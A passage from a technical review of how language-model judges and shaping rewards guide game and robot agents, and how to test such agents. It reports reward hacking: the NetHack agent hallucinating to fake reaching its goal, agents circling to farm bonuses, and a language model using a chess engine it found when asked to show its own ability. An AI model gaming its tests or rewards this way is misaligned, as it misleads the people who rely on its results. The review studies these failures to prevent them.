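maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

where r is the game reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The researchers prove that a single overestimate breaks this condition, even if the estimates for all the following states are cautious.

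The proof compares upper limits on the damage, and a higher limit does not guarantee worse play. It also assumes that the game's current state shows whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction, which is not true of instructions such as "reach the door without touching a skull". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for judges such as ELLM-, which look at a stretch of play.

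Missing rewards can also break the condition. Suppose the judge recognises one step (h = 0.5) but misses everything after it (h = 0), and the game gives no reward in between. The left side is then 0 and the right side is 0.5, even though no estimate was above the true value. The proof covers a judge whose estimates are consistently low, but it does not show that scattered missing rewards are safe.

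### Paying once, and less for common signals

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), makes two changes to the reward. The judge pays once for each instruction, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. It also pays less for instructions that it seems to recognise everywhere. The reward is

r = max(I − f, 0)

where I is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which it passed. If the judge counted "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 2% of steps, doing it earns 0.98. If it counted the instruction as fulfilled at 60% of steps, whatever the agent was doing, the reward falls to 0.40.

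The threshold comes from a set of correct pairs, and the aim is for at least 90% of them to pass. (The published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of their similarities, which would reject most of them. The judges' reported results, with about 95% or more of correct pairs accepted, suggest that the actual program does otherwise.)

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
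| Pixl2R, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, paid once | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved on the original rewards by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. But in most cases the agent did worse with the original rewards than without them, so DEIR alone is the more useful comparison. BiMI alone never beat DEIR. The two together did much better than DEIR alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in MiniGrid, and much worse in Crafter. BiMI therefore removed most of the harm in two games, and the instructions clearly helped in one of them.

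In Crafter, lowering the reward for frequent signals made the agent perform worse. A Crafter agent has to drink, eat and sleep repeatedly to survive, and the formula reduces the reward for these necessary behaviours as well as for signals that are frequent because the judge is wrong.

### When a missing reward is worse

A missing reward can do more harm than false ones, and ELLM is the clearest example. Its agent coped with many rewards for senseless goals, but a single missing reward, for the pickaxe, kept it from getting stone and better tools.

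False rewards are likely to do more harm when a wrong behaviour triggers them reliably, is easier than the real task, and either keeps earning reward or moves the agent on to the next instruction. ELLM's senseless goals did not keep earning reward, which limited the harm. Missing rewards are likely to do more harm when the judge always misses the same step, later skills depend on that step, and neither the game nor a novelty reward otherwise encourages the agent to take it. If the judge missed the step only half the time, the step would still earn half its reward on average.

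How much a stricter judge helps also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a stricter version of the judge in the opening example accepts 60% of successes and 0.5% of failures. When the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the stricter judge raises the share of rewards that are deserved from 15% to 55%. When the agent succeeds half the time, the stricter judge raises that share only from 95% to 99%, and the agent loses a third of the rewards it had been earning for real successes.

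This suggests starting strict and relaxing later, but OIR's results with low thresholds suggest the opposite, probably because a reward for a partly finished task is a useful first step for an agent early in training. Huang and colleagues make a similar concession, and add that their very long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

### Making a video judge stricter

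Newer judges often answer a question about a video instead of comparing embeddings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested one such judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, on simulated robot arms. It had to answer whether each attempt had succeeded. In a nut-assembly task, the judge's rewards rose steadily during training while true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The judge tended to mark attempts as successful as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

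The simulator's own test of success exposed this gap. SIMA 2's first ASKA experiment had no such outside test.

Gumbsch and colleagues responded by rewriting the judge's instruction before training. Their method, Demo2Reward, works as follows:

1. A person or a scripted controller provides 3 to 10 demonstrations, with a label for when the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible step. Clips that end before the task is complete are examples of failure.
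3. A second model reads the instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new wording.
4. The program keeps the new wording if it scores better on the clips, and repeats this 100 times.

The score is the share of failures that the judge rejects plus 0.01 times the share of successes it accepts, so false positives affect it far more than missed successes do. In a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% of failures to none, while the share of successes accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007.

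A judge that rejects everything would score almost as high, at 1.000, and once the search finds a wording that produces such a judge, it rarely finds a better one. The researchers therefore run the search ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

The new wordings describe what the finished task looks like and which small deviations to ignore. Some are odd, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the model represents the picture.

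The zero false positive rate applies to clips from demonstrations that eventually succeeded. These clips include unfinished attempts but not the strange behaviour that an agent may discover by trial and error. The true success rate after training is better evidence, and it rose by up to 40% on the simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the agent did about as well as one trained with a hand-made test of success. The method could be tried in games, but it needs demonstrations, and the researchers warn that it may fail if the view changes between the demonstrations and training.

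A simpler way to make a judge stricter is to require more confidence. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm partly on imagined attempts from a video world model. They tested their judge on 40 attempts labelled by people, and it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when it gave plain yes-or-no answers. They then counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

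This suits their training method, which imitates attempts judged successful and discards the rest. Wrongly rejecting an attempt wastes only the computing time needed to imagine another, but wrongly accepting one gives the robot a failure to copy. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from it.

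### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

A judge may find it easier to choose the better of two pictures than to decide whether one shows success. A program can also repeat the comparison to correct occasional mistakes. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) does this with a rating system borrowed from chess.

During training, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pictures from the agent's latest attempt with the best picture so far. Any that look closer to the goal join a list of up to ten candidates, and further comparisons between these candidates adjust their ratings. If candidates i and j have ratings eᵢ and eⱼ, the expected result for i is

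Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/C))

and after a comparison with result Sᵢ, its rating changes by T(Sᵢ − Eᵢ). The constants C and T control how sensitive the ratings are. With the usual chess scoring and T = 32, a win between equally rated candidates is worth 16 points, so one mistaken win moves a poor candidate up only a little.

Every 5,000 steps, the picture that the judge rates highest becomes the agent's target. The closer the agent's current view is to this target, the higher its reward, with closeness measured by a network trained to compress pictures from the game or simulator. The judge never rewards the agent directly, so a single rating error affects the reward only if it changes which picture is rated highest.

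Asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if its errors vary. If the judge were correct 80% of the time and each answer were independent, a majority of 11 answers would be wrong about 1% of the time. But if the judge always picks a picture of the arm touching a closed drawer over one of the drawer half open, repeating the comparison will give the same wrong answer.

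GoalLadder succeeded in about 95% of attempts on average, compared with about 45% for the best competing method. The tests covered two simple control problems, including driving a car up a hill, and five tasks for a simulated robot arm, with three runs each. That competing method also learns from comparisons, but it had to train a reward model from the same small number of answers, which was probably too few.

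The method also assumes that one picture can show success. In Crafter, a picture can show that the agent has a pickaxe, but not whether it stayed near the trees on the way or killed a cow that the player wanted to keep.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) also uses pictures as goals, but takes them from later in the same video. These labels need no judge and are always correct in the narrow sense that the picture did follow. But matching a picture may not achieve what the person who chose it had in mind.

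### The agent that hallucinated its goal

All of the remedies above improve the judge, but an agent can also exploit the game's own test of success. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game, an agent learned to do this with help from a language model's rewards, even though the rewards themselves were sensible.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked Llama 2 to compare pairs of messages that *NetHack* displays, such as "The door opens." They then trained a small network to give each message a value r, so that the chance of preferring message 1 to message 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). The agent earns

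r / N^β if r is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode, β controls how fast repeated messages lose value, and ε is a threshold that filters out weak preferences. Like BiMI, this pays less for frequent signals.

The rewards generally worked well. An agent trained only on them got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and it fought and survived more like a human player. Klissarov and colleagues then combined these rewards with a game reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

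Replays showed that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and waited until the monster looked like the oracle. The success test checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so the agent received the full reward.

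An agent trained on the game reward alone did not discover this trick. The language model's rewards taught the survival skills that made it possible, and the faulty test made it worth doing. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce unwanted behaviour together, so checking each reward on its own would have missed the problem.

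With the test changed to reject success during hallucination, the agent still learned to find the real oracle, though less often. Rewording Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning also led the agent to go down into the dungeon to look for the oracle, even with the faulty test in place. Changing the test closes the loophole, but rewording the prompt is much less dependable because a designer could not have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

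Wording can also matter because the original instruction is ambiguous. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine that it found in its environment. When the prompt linked to a definition of ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Hoang did not train the model on the task, so the result does not show that a clearer instruction would stop an agent from using the engine if it earns reward for winning.

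## Adding guidance without changing what counts as winning

The *NetHack* agent could earn its reward without finding the oracle because the game's test of success was faulty. When the designer trusts a game's win signal, the language model's guidance can be added to it and only has to help the agent win sooner. But even sensible guidance can change which behaviour earns the most reward, especially when the agent can earn the same bonus repeatedly.

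### How a bonus can beat winning

Suppose an agent needs a key to win a game. Winning is worth 1 point and comes 10 steps after the agent picks up the key. A language model suggests that picking up the key is useful, so the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time it happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the key and going on to win is worth 0.1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.00. But the agent can also drop the key and pick it up again every two steps, which is worth

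0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

Circling is worth five times as much as winning, and twelve pick-ups are enough to overtake it.

This happens in practice too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku write reward programs for MiniGrid puzzles. One program, for a puzzle with a key and a door, gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle in about 5% of attempts.

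Haiku's programs raised average success in that puzzle from 2.3% to 58.3% over ten runs, but the standard deviation was 47 points. In a small level with lava, they cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the game reward,

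F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the key game is 0.1 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, picking up the key gives an added reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Dropping it one step later gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099, so the agent gains nothing by picking up the key and dropping it.

| Behaviour | Game reward alone | With 0.1 per pick-up | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
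| Pick up the key and win | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pick up and drop the key forever | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |

The agent that wins also gives back the 0.099 it received. It loses 0.001 for each step it holds the key and the rest on the last step, when the potential falls to zero.

The proof that this works for any potential takes a few lines. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

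[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, the added reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the episode began but not on anything the agent did. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. In a game that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

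The proof does not require the potential to be accurate. Even if a language model gave every dead end a high potential, the best policy would not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the game reward, can make a worse policy look best in some game, unless the designer knows more about the game. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, 2011) extended the guarantee to games with several players, where shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

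### Conditions that are easy to break

The final potential must be zero no matter how the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit. Otherwise, an agent that runs out of time while holding the key keeps part of its bonus.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) checked the theorem on a game with three states. The best policy stayed the same even when the potentials were 10 to 20 times as large as the game's reward. However, the paper's figures imply that the final potential was not set to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper lists the best policy's value as 0.71, but a final potential of zero would have given −0.10. By the same arithmetic, a final potential of −3 would have made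 it better never to finish the game.

Plans cause a subtler problem, because the potential then depends on the current subgoal as well as the state. Hounwanou and colleagues propose that a language model score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing subgoal g. Their formula, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the same subgoal at both ends of a step. When the subgoal changes from g₁ to g₂ at step k, the terms no longer cancel, and the sum keeps an extra

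γᵏ[Φ(sₖ, g₁) − Φ(sₖ, g₂)]

If the agent has just completed the old subgoal (a score of 1) and not begun the new one (a score of 0), it keeps one discounted point. This is an ordinary bonus for completing subgoals, which can change the best policy. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation. The problem could not show up in the paper's game experiment because the researchers turned the shaping off to save the roughly two model calls per step that it needed.

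The potential should also stay below the reward for winning. If the reward for a win is 1 and the state before it has a potential of 3, the winning step has a reward of 1 − 3 = −2. The episode's total is still correct, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid that step.

Even a potential that meets all these conditions can slow learning down. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. A bad potential therefore gives the agent worse starting estimates, which take more experience to correct. A good potential can also fail to help. In a 25 by 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state, the best possible guidance, as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its own initial estimates were 0 or slightly above, but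 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

### Scores from unreliable rankings

A language model is more likely to know which of two situations is better than to give each a consistent number. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used this to build a reward:

1. A program samples pairs of consecutive states from the game.
2. A language model reads a description of the task and of both states, and ranks one above the other.
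3. A small network learns a score σ(s) for each state from these rankings, with the same formula that *Motif* uses for messages.
4. The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁).

The method can query the model about the same pair several times. If the model ranks b above a in 9 of 10 answers, the best-fitting difference in score for that pair alone is ln(9/1), or about 2.2. With 6 of 10 it is about 0.4, and with 5 of 10 it is 0. The agent therefore receives almost no reward for a step when the model's answers about it are split nearly evenly.

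Lin and colleagues tested four models on grid puzzles with zero, one or two locked doors. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | No locked door | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

The score network was usually more accurate than the rankings it learned from, presumably because errors on similar states partly cancel. When it learned from Mixtral's rankings and there was no locked door, the network was right 89% of the time.

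With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents whose reward was the change in score learned fastest and did best. Those rewarded with the score itself, as in most earlier work, usually did worse. With one answer per pair from either weaker model, every method failed on the puzzles with locked doors. Five answers per pair from Mixtral led to the fastest learning and the highest rewards in all the tests that used them.

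The researchers also added random errors to correct rankings for the puzzle with two locked doors, with accuracies from 60% to 90% and 1 to 10 answers per pair. At 60% accuracy, ten answers per pair raised the agent's result from zero to almost the best possible. These errors were independent, so repetition averaged them out. If a model made the same mistake every time, repetition would produce a confident but wrong score, as it would with repeated comparisons in GoalLadder. A consistent error of this kind may have affected a simulated hopping robot. The researchers asked the models which state was faster, and the weaker models' rankings encouraged the robot to speed up rather than to move forward without falling. For this robot, using the score itself worked better than using the change in score.

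This is not quite the method that Ng and colleagues proved safe, although the researchers call their score a potential function. The reward leaves out γ and appears to replace the game reward instead of adding to it. The researchers also found that their agents exploited the reward unless they added a penalty for each step or extra discounting, though the exact size of the penalty mattered less than with the plain score.

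### A version with the guarantee

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) kept the comparisons but used the proper potential-based formula. A small vision model compares pairs of pictures, and a network learns scores from its answers. The program maps each score to between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for success, and sets the final potential to zero. The guarantee also covers potentials that change over time, as this one does while the network learns.

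They tested this on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as opening a window or a microwave. The models labelled 48% to 75% of pairs correctly. Always choosing the same picture would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever it showed. Even so, shaping sped up learning in the five tasks with better labels and helped slightly in the two where the labels were no better than chance. A competing method learned a reward from the same kind of labels and added it directly to the task reward. It did about as well as shaping in two of the five tasks but interfered with learning in the other three.

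In another test, on opening a door, the researchers replaced the vision model with a program that gave wrong labels at a fixed rate. Labels that were right just 60% of the time sped up learning. With every label wrong, the agent at first did worse than one trained without shaping, but it still learned the task. These results strongly support the theorem in practice, though reaching for one object with a robot arm is a much simpler task than playing a game like Crafter.

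### Why the guarantee rules out a story

A potential that can't change the best policy also can't teach a style of play. In *9:05*, suppose the potential rises when the agent takes a shower. The agent gains a reward for showering but loses it by the end of the episode, so the shower adds nothing to the total and still delays the win. Early in training, the agent may shower for the reward, but as it learns the true value of each route, it will skip the shower and leave for work.

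Story Shaping works because its rewards for matching triples are not potential-based. They change which way of winning is best, which is what a designer wants from a story. A designer who wants an agent to learn quickly and also behave in a certain way could use a potential for hints about how to win and separate bonuses for the desired behavior. The potential would then preserve the best policy for the game reward and bonuses combined.

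### Setting the weight

As in the earlier example from *9:05*, the bonuses have to be large enough to pay for the detour. If a win is worth W and a detour delays it by d steps, then at the moment when the direct route would have won, the detour has cost

W(1 − γᵈ)

In *9:05*, a win is worth 5 and the detour takes about nine steps. With γ = 0.99, a nine-step delay reduces the win's discounted value by 5 × (1 − 0.99⁹), or about 0.43, so the agent would take the detour for bonuses totalling 0.5 but not 0.3. (This assumes the bonuses arrive when the direct route would have won, which is close enough at this discount.) With the discount factor of 0.9 that Peng and colleagues used, the reduction is 3.06, seven times as much. A designer who changes the discount factor therefore has to set the weight again.

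Each event's bonus also has to exceed the reward lost on its own part of the detour. Three bonuses of 0.15 add up to 0.45, just over the total loss. But if the shower takes five of the nine steps, it reduces the agent's reward by about 0.24 and adds only 0.15, so the agent will skip the shower and do the other two things.

The bonuses also need an upper limit, because some events in a story may make winning impossible. If the agent can always win within 50 steps, a win is worth at least 5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 3.03, at the start. An episode without a win will always be worth less than this if each bonus is given only once and the bonuses total less than 3. A smaller total is still safer when winning is uncertain. A bonus of 0.5 can justify giving up as much as 10 percentage points of the chance to win, since a tenth of 5 is 0.5.

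It makes sense to start with a weight that makes the goal reward slightly larger than the reward the agent loses by taking the detour, and to watch the win rate. The calculation assumes the agent finds the best policy, and real agents often don't. In DLLM, both halving and doubling the goal rewards lowered the Crafter score. A larger weight also increases the harm from false positive rewards, since they encourage detours too.

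### Other safeguards and their price

Giving each bonus only once per episode stops the loop in the key game, but it doesn't preserve the best policy. As Wang and colleagues note, a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. If the key game also had an unlocked way to win, a single bonus of 0.1 would justify a detour of up to ten steps to fetch a key the agent didn't need. This is useful if the bonus is meant to make the agent follow a story, but it distorts the task if the bonus is only meant as a hint about how to win. One-time bonuses also work poorly for eating and drinking, which the agent must do repeatedly in a survival game.

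A program can instead give the bonuses as usual and subtract them all on the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends an earlier method that works this way. In tests on a MiniGrid key puzzle and a cliff-walking game, the approach kept agents from settling on a worse policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) shows that the approach requires bonuses that don't depend on the agent's future actions. Bonuses that depend on the history of an episode, such as novelty rewards, can therefore be used with a guarantee that the best policy won't change. The final deduction has to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 from 500 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 15, which could easily outweigh a win worth 1 while the agent is still learning. Like any method with this guarantee, it also removes the story's influence on the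 best policy.

If the guidance fades out over training, the agent ends up learning from the game reward alone. But if the bonuses disappear while the agent is still walking in circles, it won't have learned a route to the win. In Crafter, SGRL's action mask, which is a restriction rather than a reward, worked better when it relaxed during training than when it stayed strict. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) directly tested fading an extra reward, though for language models that answer questions. A steady linear fade did worst, lowering scores by 2.35 points on average, apparently because the extra reward faded too early. A constant weight was fairly stable but not the best, and the paper's own schedule came first or second on every dataset. A designer could reduce the risk by fading the bonuses as the win rate rises, instead of after a fixed number of steps. If the bonuses also encouraged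 a particular style of play, that style will probably fade with them, since the agent then gains by dropping any detours it involved.

The cleanest way to keep guidance separate from the game's objective is to use it only for exploration. One policy learns from the language model's goals and helps collect experience, while a second policy learns from the game reward alone. Wrong guidance then wastes attempts but never enters the second policy's reward. Du and colleagues did something close to this when they let a trained ELLM policy choose half of a new agent's exploratory moves. This approach requires a second round of training and an algorithm that can learn from another policy's choices. The second policy may also lose the first one's style of play, since nothing in its reward encourages that style.

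Wang and colleagues allowed rewards of any form and tried to catch bad ones by testing them. After a short trial run, a program flags a reward function if the agent earns a lot of shaped reward but succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Haiku then revises the function. With up to three revisions, success in the key-and-door puzzle rose to 97.6%. Much of the gain seems to come from a list of common mistakes included in the prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt included the same list and a full description of the game, revision had no statistically clear benefit for any of three models. The check also gave false alarms, and in a small test on one puzzle, results were better without it.

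### When every reward comes from a model

All of these methods except the one-time bonus eventually return the agent to the game reward, so they need a game reward that is worth optimizing. The original ELLM agents trained without any reward from the game, and in SIMA 2's self-improvement in ASKA, the judge's scores were the only reward. Potential-based shaping in ASKA would preserve the best policy under the judge's scores, even if the judge was wrong. If the judge accepts any attempt that ends with the agent standing at a table, doing that remains the best policy, and a good potential only helps the agent learn it sooner.

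## Testing whether the agent learned what was intended

If a judge wrongly rewards an agent for standing at a table, the agent's training results may look like those of an agent that makes pickaxes. A tester therefore needs evidence from outside training.

### Use a measure that did not supply the reward

If the game exposes its internal state, a short program can check whether there is a pickaxe in the pack. Otherwise, the check has to use on-screen messages, human raters or a second model acting as judge. One shortcut is to measure how well the agent predicts recorded human actions. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which introduced the first SIMA agent, found that this measure is at best weakly related to how well an agent plays, except for the most basic skills.

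Human raters need strict rules, and their scores need a human baseline to show how hard the tasks are under those rules. The raters for the first SIMA agent had each played the game for at least 16 hours, and they marked as failed any attempt that began with irrelevant actions. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a space survival game, the agent succeeded 34% of the time. Experienced players succeeded only 60% of the time under the same rules, partly because they took irrelevant actions such as opening the starship menu before recharging a tool.

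A second judge model costs less than human reviewers but may make the same mistakes as the first. People can catch these mistakes by reviewing a small sample of attempts. If they reject 40 of 100 attempts that the training judge accepted near the end of training, then about 40% of the agent's rewards in that period were false. The sample has to come from late in training because the agent may by then behave in ways that earlier tests of the judge didn't cover. *SIMA 2* reports no such check for its first ASKA experiment.

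### Find out what the text contributed

A good independent score doesn't show that the agent used its text, because an agent in a room with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot can guess what to do. Comparison agents help separate the possible explanations.

| Comparison agent | What it would mean if this agent did about as well |
|---|---|
| No text | The scene or the game reward was enough |
| Shuffled or random text | The meaning of the text added little |
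| Novelty reward only | Any push to explore would have helped as much |
| Correct text written by people | The writer model's errors cost little |
| No text, same total compute | Extra practice explains the gain |

An agent tested without text should also train without it. If the tester removes the text only at test time, the agent may fail because the input is unfamiliar. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) masked direction words such as "left" during both training and testing, and the agent still navigated fairly well. In an earlier study that masked them only during testing, success dropped almost to zero.

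A version of the first SIMA agent that trained without language succeeded on 11% of the *No Man's Sky* tasks, so the full agent clearly used its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), by contrast, a robot model succeeded on 47.8% of tabletop tasks with instructions and 44.6% when it had trained without them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the picture was usually enough to identify the task.

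An experiment that predates large language models shows why a shuffled-text comparison is useful. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a player for the strategy game *Civilization II* that learned to use the official manual. It won 53.7% of games within 100 steps, compared with 26.1% for the best version without text. A version given the manual's words in random order won 40.3%. About half of the apparent benefit of reading therefore remained when the text was shuffled, probably because the text-using versions had larger networks.

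The comparison with novelty-seeking matters because it has reversed conclusions before. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a novelty reward alone often beat rewards based on instructions.

Comparing methods at equal budgets can also change how a result is interpreted. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) let a learner ask a small Qwen model for advice in a grid game. On one task, the learner's average reward was 0.093 with no advice, 0.056 when it asked at every step, and 0.122 when a controller chose when to ask, which it did about 75 times over 60 episodes. But the controller had no clear advantage, on either of two tasks, over a learner that made the same number of requests early in each episode. Most of the gain seems to come from asking a moderate number of times, not from the controller's timing. The controller's lead over no advice also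 shrank to 0.016, within the margin of error, by episode 500, so a tester should compare agents at several points in training.

### Test obedience as well as achievement

Suppose an agent ignores its instructions and always follows one learned routine: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone, place a furnace. If a tester gives it five instructions, one for each of these goals, and counts an attempt as a success when the agent reaches the goal, the agent scores 100%.

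Volovikova and colleagues use a strict rule that detects this by failing any attempt with extra achievements. The rule is part of FOCUS, their set of more than 900 instructions for CrafText. The agent with one routine would pass only the furnace instruction, assuming that the rule allows the steps a goal requires.

The agent must also choose the DONE action to show that it has finished. The original CrafText instead ends an episode as soon as the agent fulfils the instruction, so an agent told to collect wood would pass even if it was about to build everything else. Volovikova and colleagues also gave agents in the original benchmark one-fiftieth of the game's usual reward for each new achievement. If each is normally worth one point, ten extra achievements add 0.2 to the 1 point for following the instruction, so training slightly encourages agents to pursue achievements they weren't asked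 for.

Testers should apply the strict rule carefully in long tasks, because an agent must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and these actions also count as achievements. A tester could exempt them unless the instruction forbids them.

Another good test is to give the agent different instructions from the same starting point. If it collects wood in 90% of attempts when told to collect wood, and in 85% when told to drink, the instruction has little effect on whether it collects wood. A tester can also change the instruction halfway through an attempt and check whether the agent switches to the new task.

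### Reword the instruction, then change its meaning

FOCUS has two sets of unfamiliar instructions. One rewords goals from training, so "Consume beef and create a stone pickaxe" becomes "Devour cow meat and create a stone pickaxe". The other combines familiar goals that never appeared together in training, such as eating beef and making a stone sword.

The two tests can rank agents differently. In the original CrafText experiments, an agent that received plans from GPT-4 scored 0.45 on training instructions, 0.35 on reworded ones and 0.28 on new combinations. An agent that received the instructions directly scored 0.40, 0.36 and 0.22. The plans helped with new combinations but made the agent more sensitive to wording. Volovikova and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 wrote unfamiliar plans when the wording changed. A tester can check this by comparing the plans for the original and reworded instructions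 before running the agent.

A stable score on reworded instructions is reassuring only if the agent also responds when the meaning changes. The robot models in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) performed well on reworded instructions because they ignored the wording. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object.

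An agent may also fail because it is clumsy rather than because it misunderstood the instruction. *RoboFollow* (2026) therefore scores a robot's intent separately from its success. With familiar instructions, one model chose the right target at least 99% of the time in two types of scene, but its intent score dropped sharply after small changes. In a game, a tester could record whether the agent walks towards the iron, even if a zombie kills it on the way.

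### Corrupt the text in known doses

The tests so far use text that fits the game, but a writer model's text often doesn't. To measure how much error an agent can tolerate, a tester can add errors deliberately:

1. Start with a plan or story that a person has checked.
2. Make versions with one, two and three errors of a single type, such as a missing step, a step that needs an absent object, or two steps in reverse order.
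3. At each dose, make several versions with the errors in different places.
4. Score every attempt against the original task, and plot success against the number of errors.
5. Add the score of an agent without text to the plot for comparison.

The text starts to do more harm than good at the dose where the curve drops below the no-text score. A flat curve can mean that the agent tolerates errors or that it ignores the text, and the no-text score helps to tell these apart. The tester can add the errors before training, to see whether the agent can learn from flawed text, or afterwards, to see whether a trained agent can cope with it.

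In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to follow written directions through simulated houses, then added errors to the directions after training. They used roughly 800 to 1,600 altered instructions for each type of error.

| Errors in the instruction | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|
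| One wrong room | 6.7% |
| One wrong object | 8.5% |
| One wrong room and one wrong object | 11.5% |
| One wrong direction | 18.6% |
| All three | 30.6% |

A single wrong direction did more damage than a wrong room and a wrong object together, so counting errors without separating them by type would be misleading. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar pattern in two robot models, which reacted little when an instruction named an absent object but strongly when direction words were changed.

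*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) reports the closest test of guidance written by a language model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program for a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box. The researchers replaced one or two of the program's eight parts with random actions, then used the program to help train an agent. They did this for five of the parts, replacing each one alone and every pair, with five training runs for each case.

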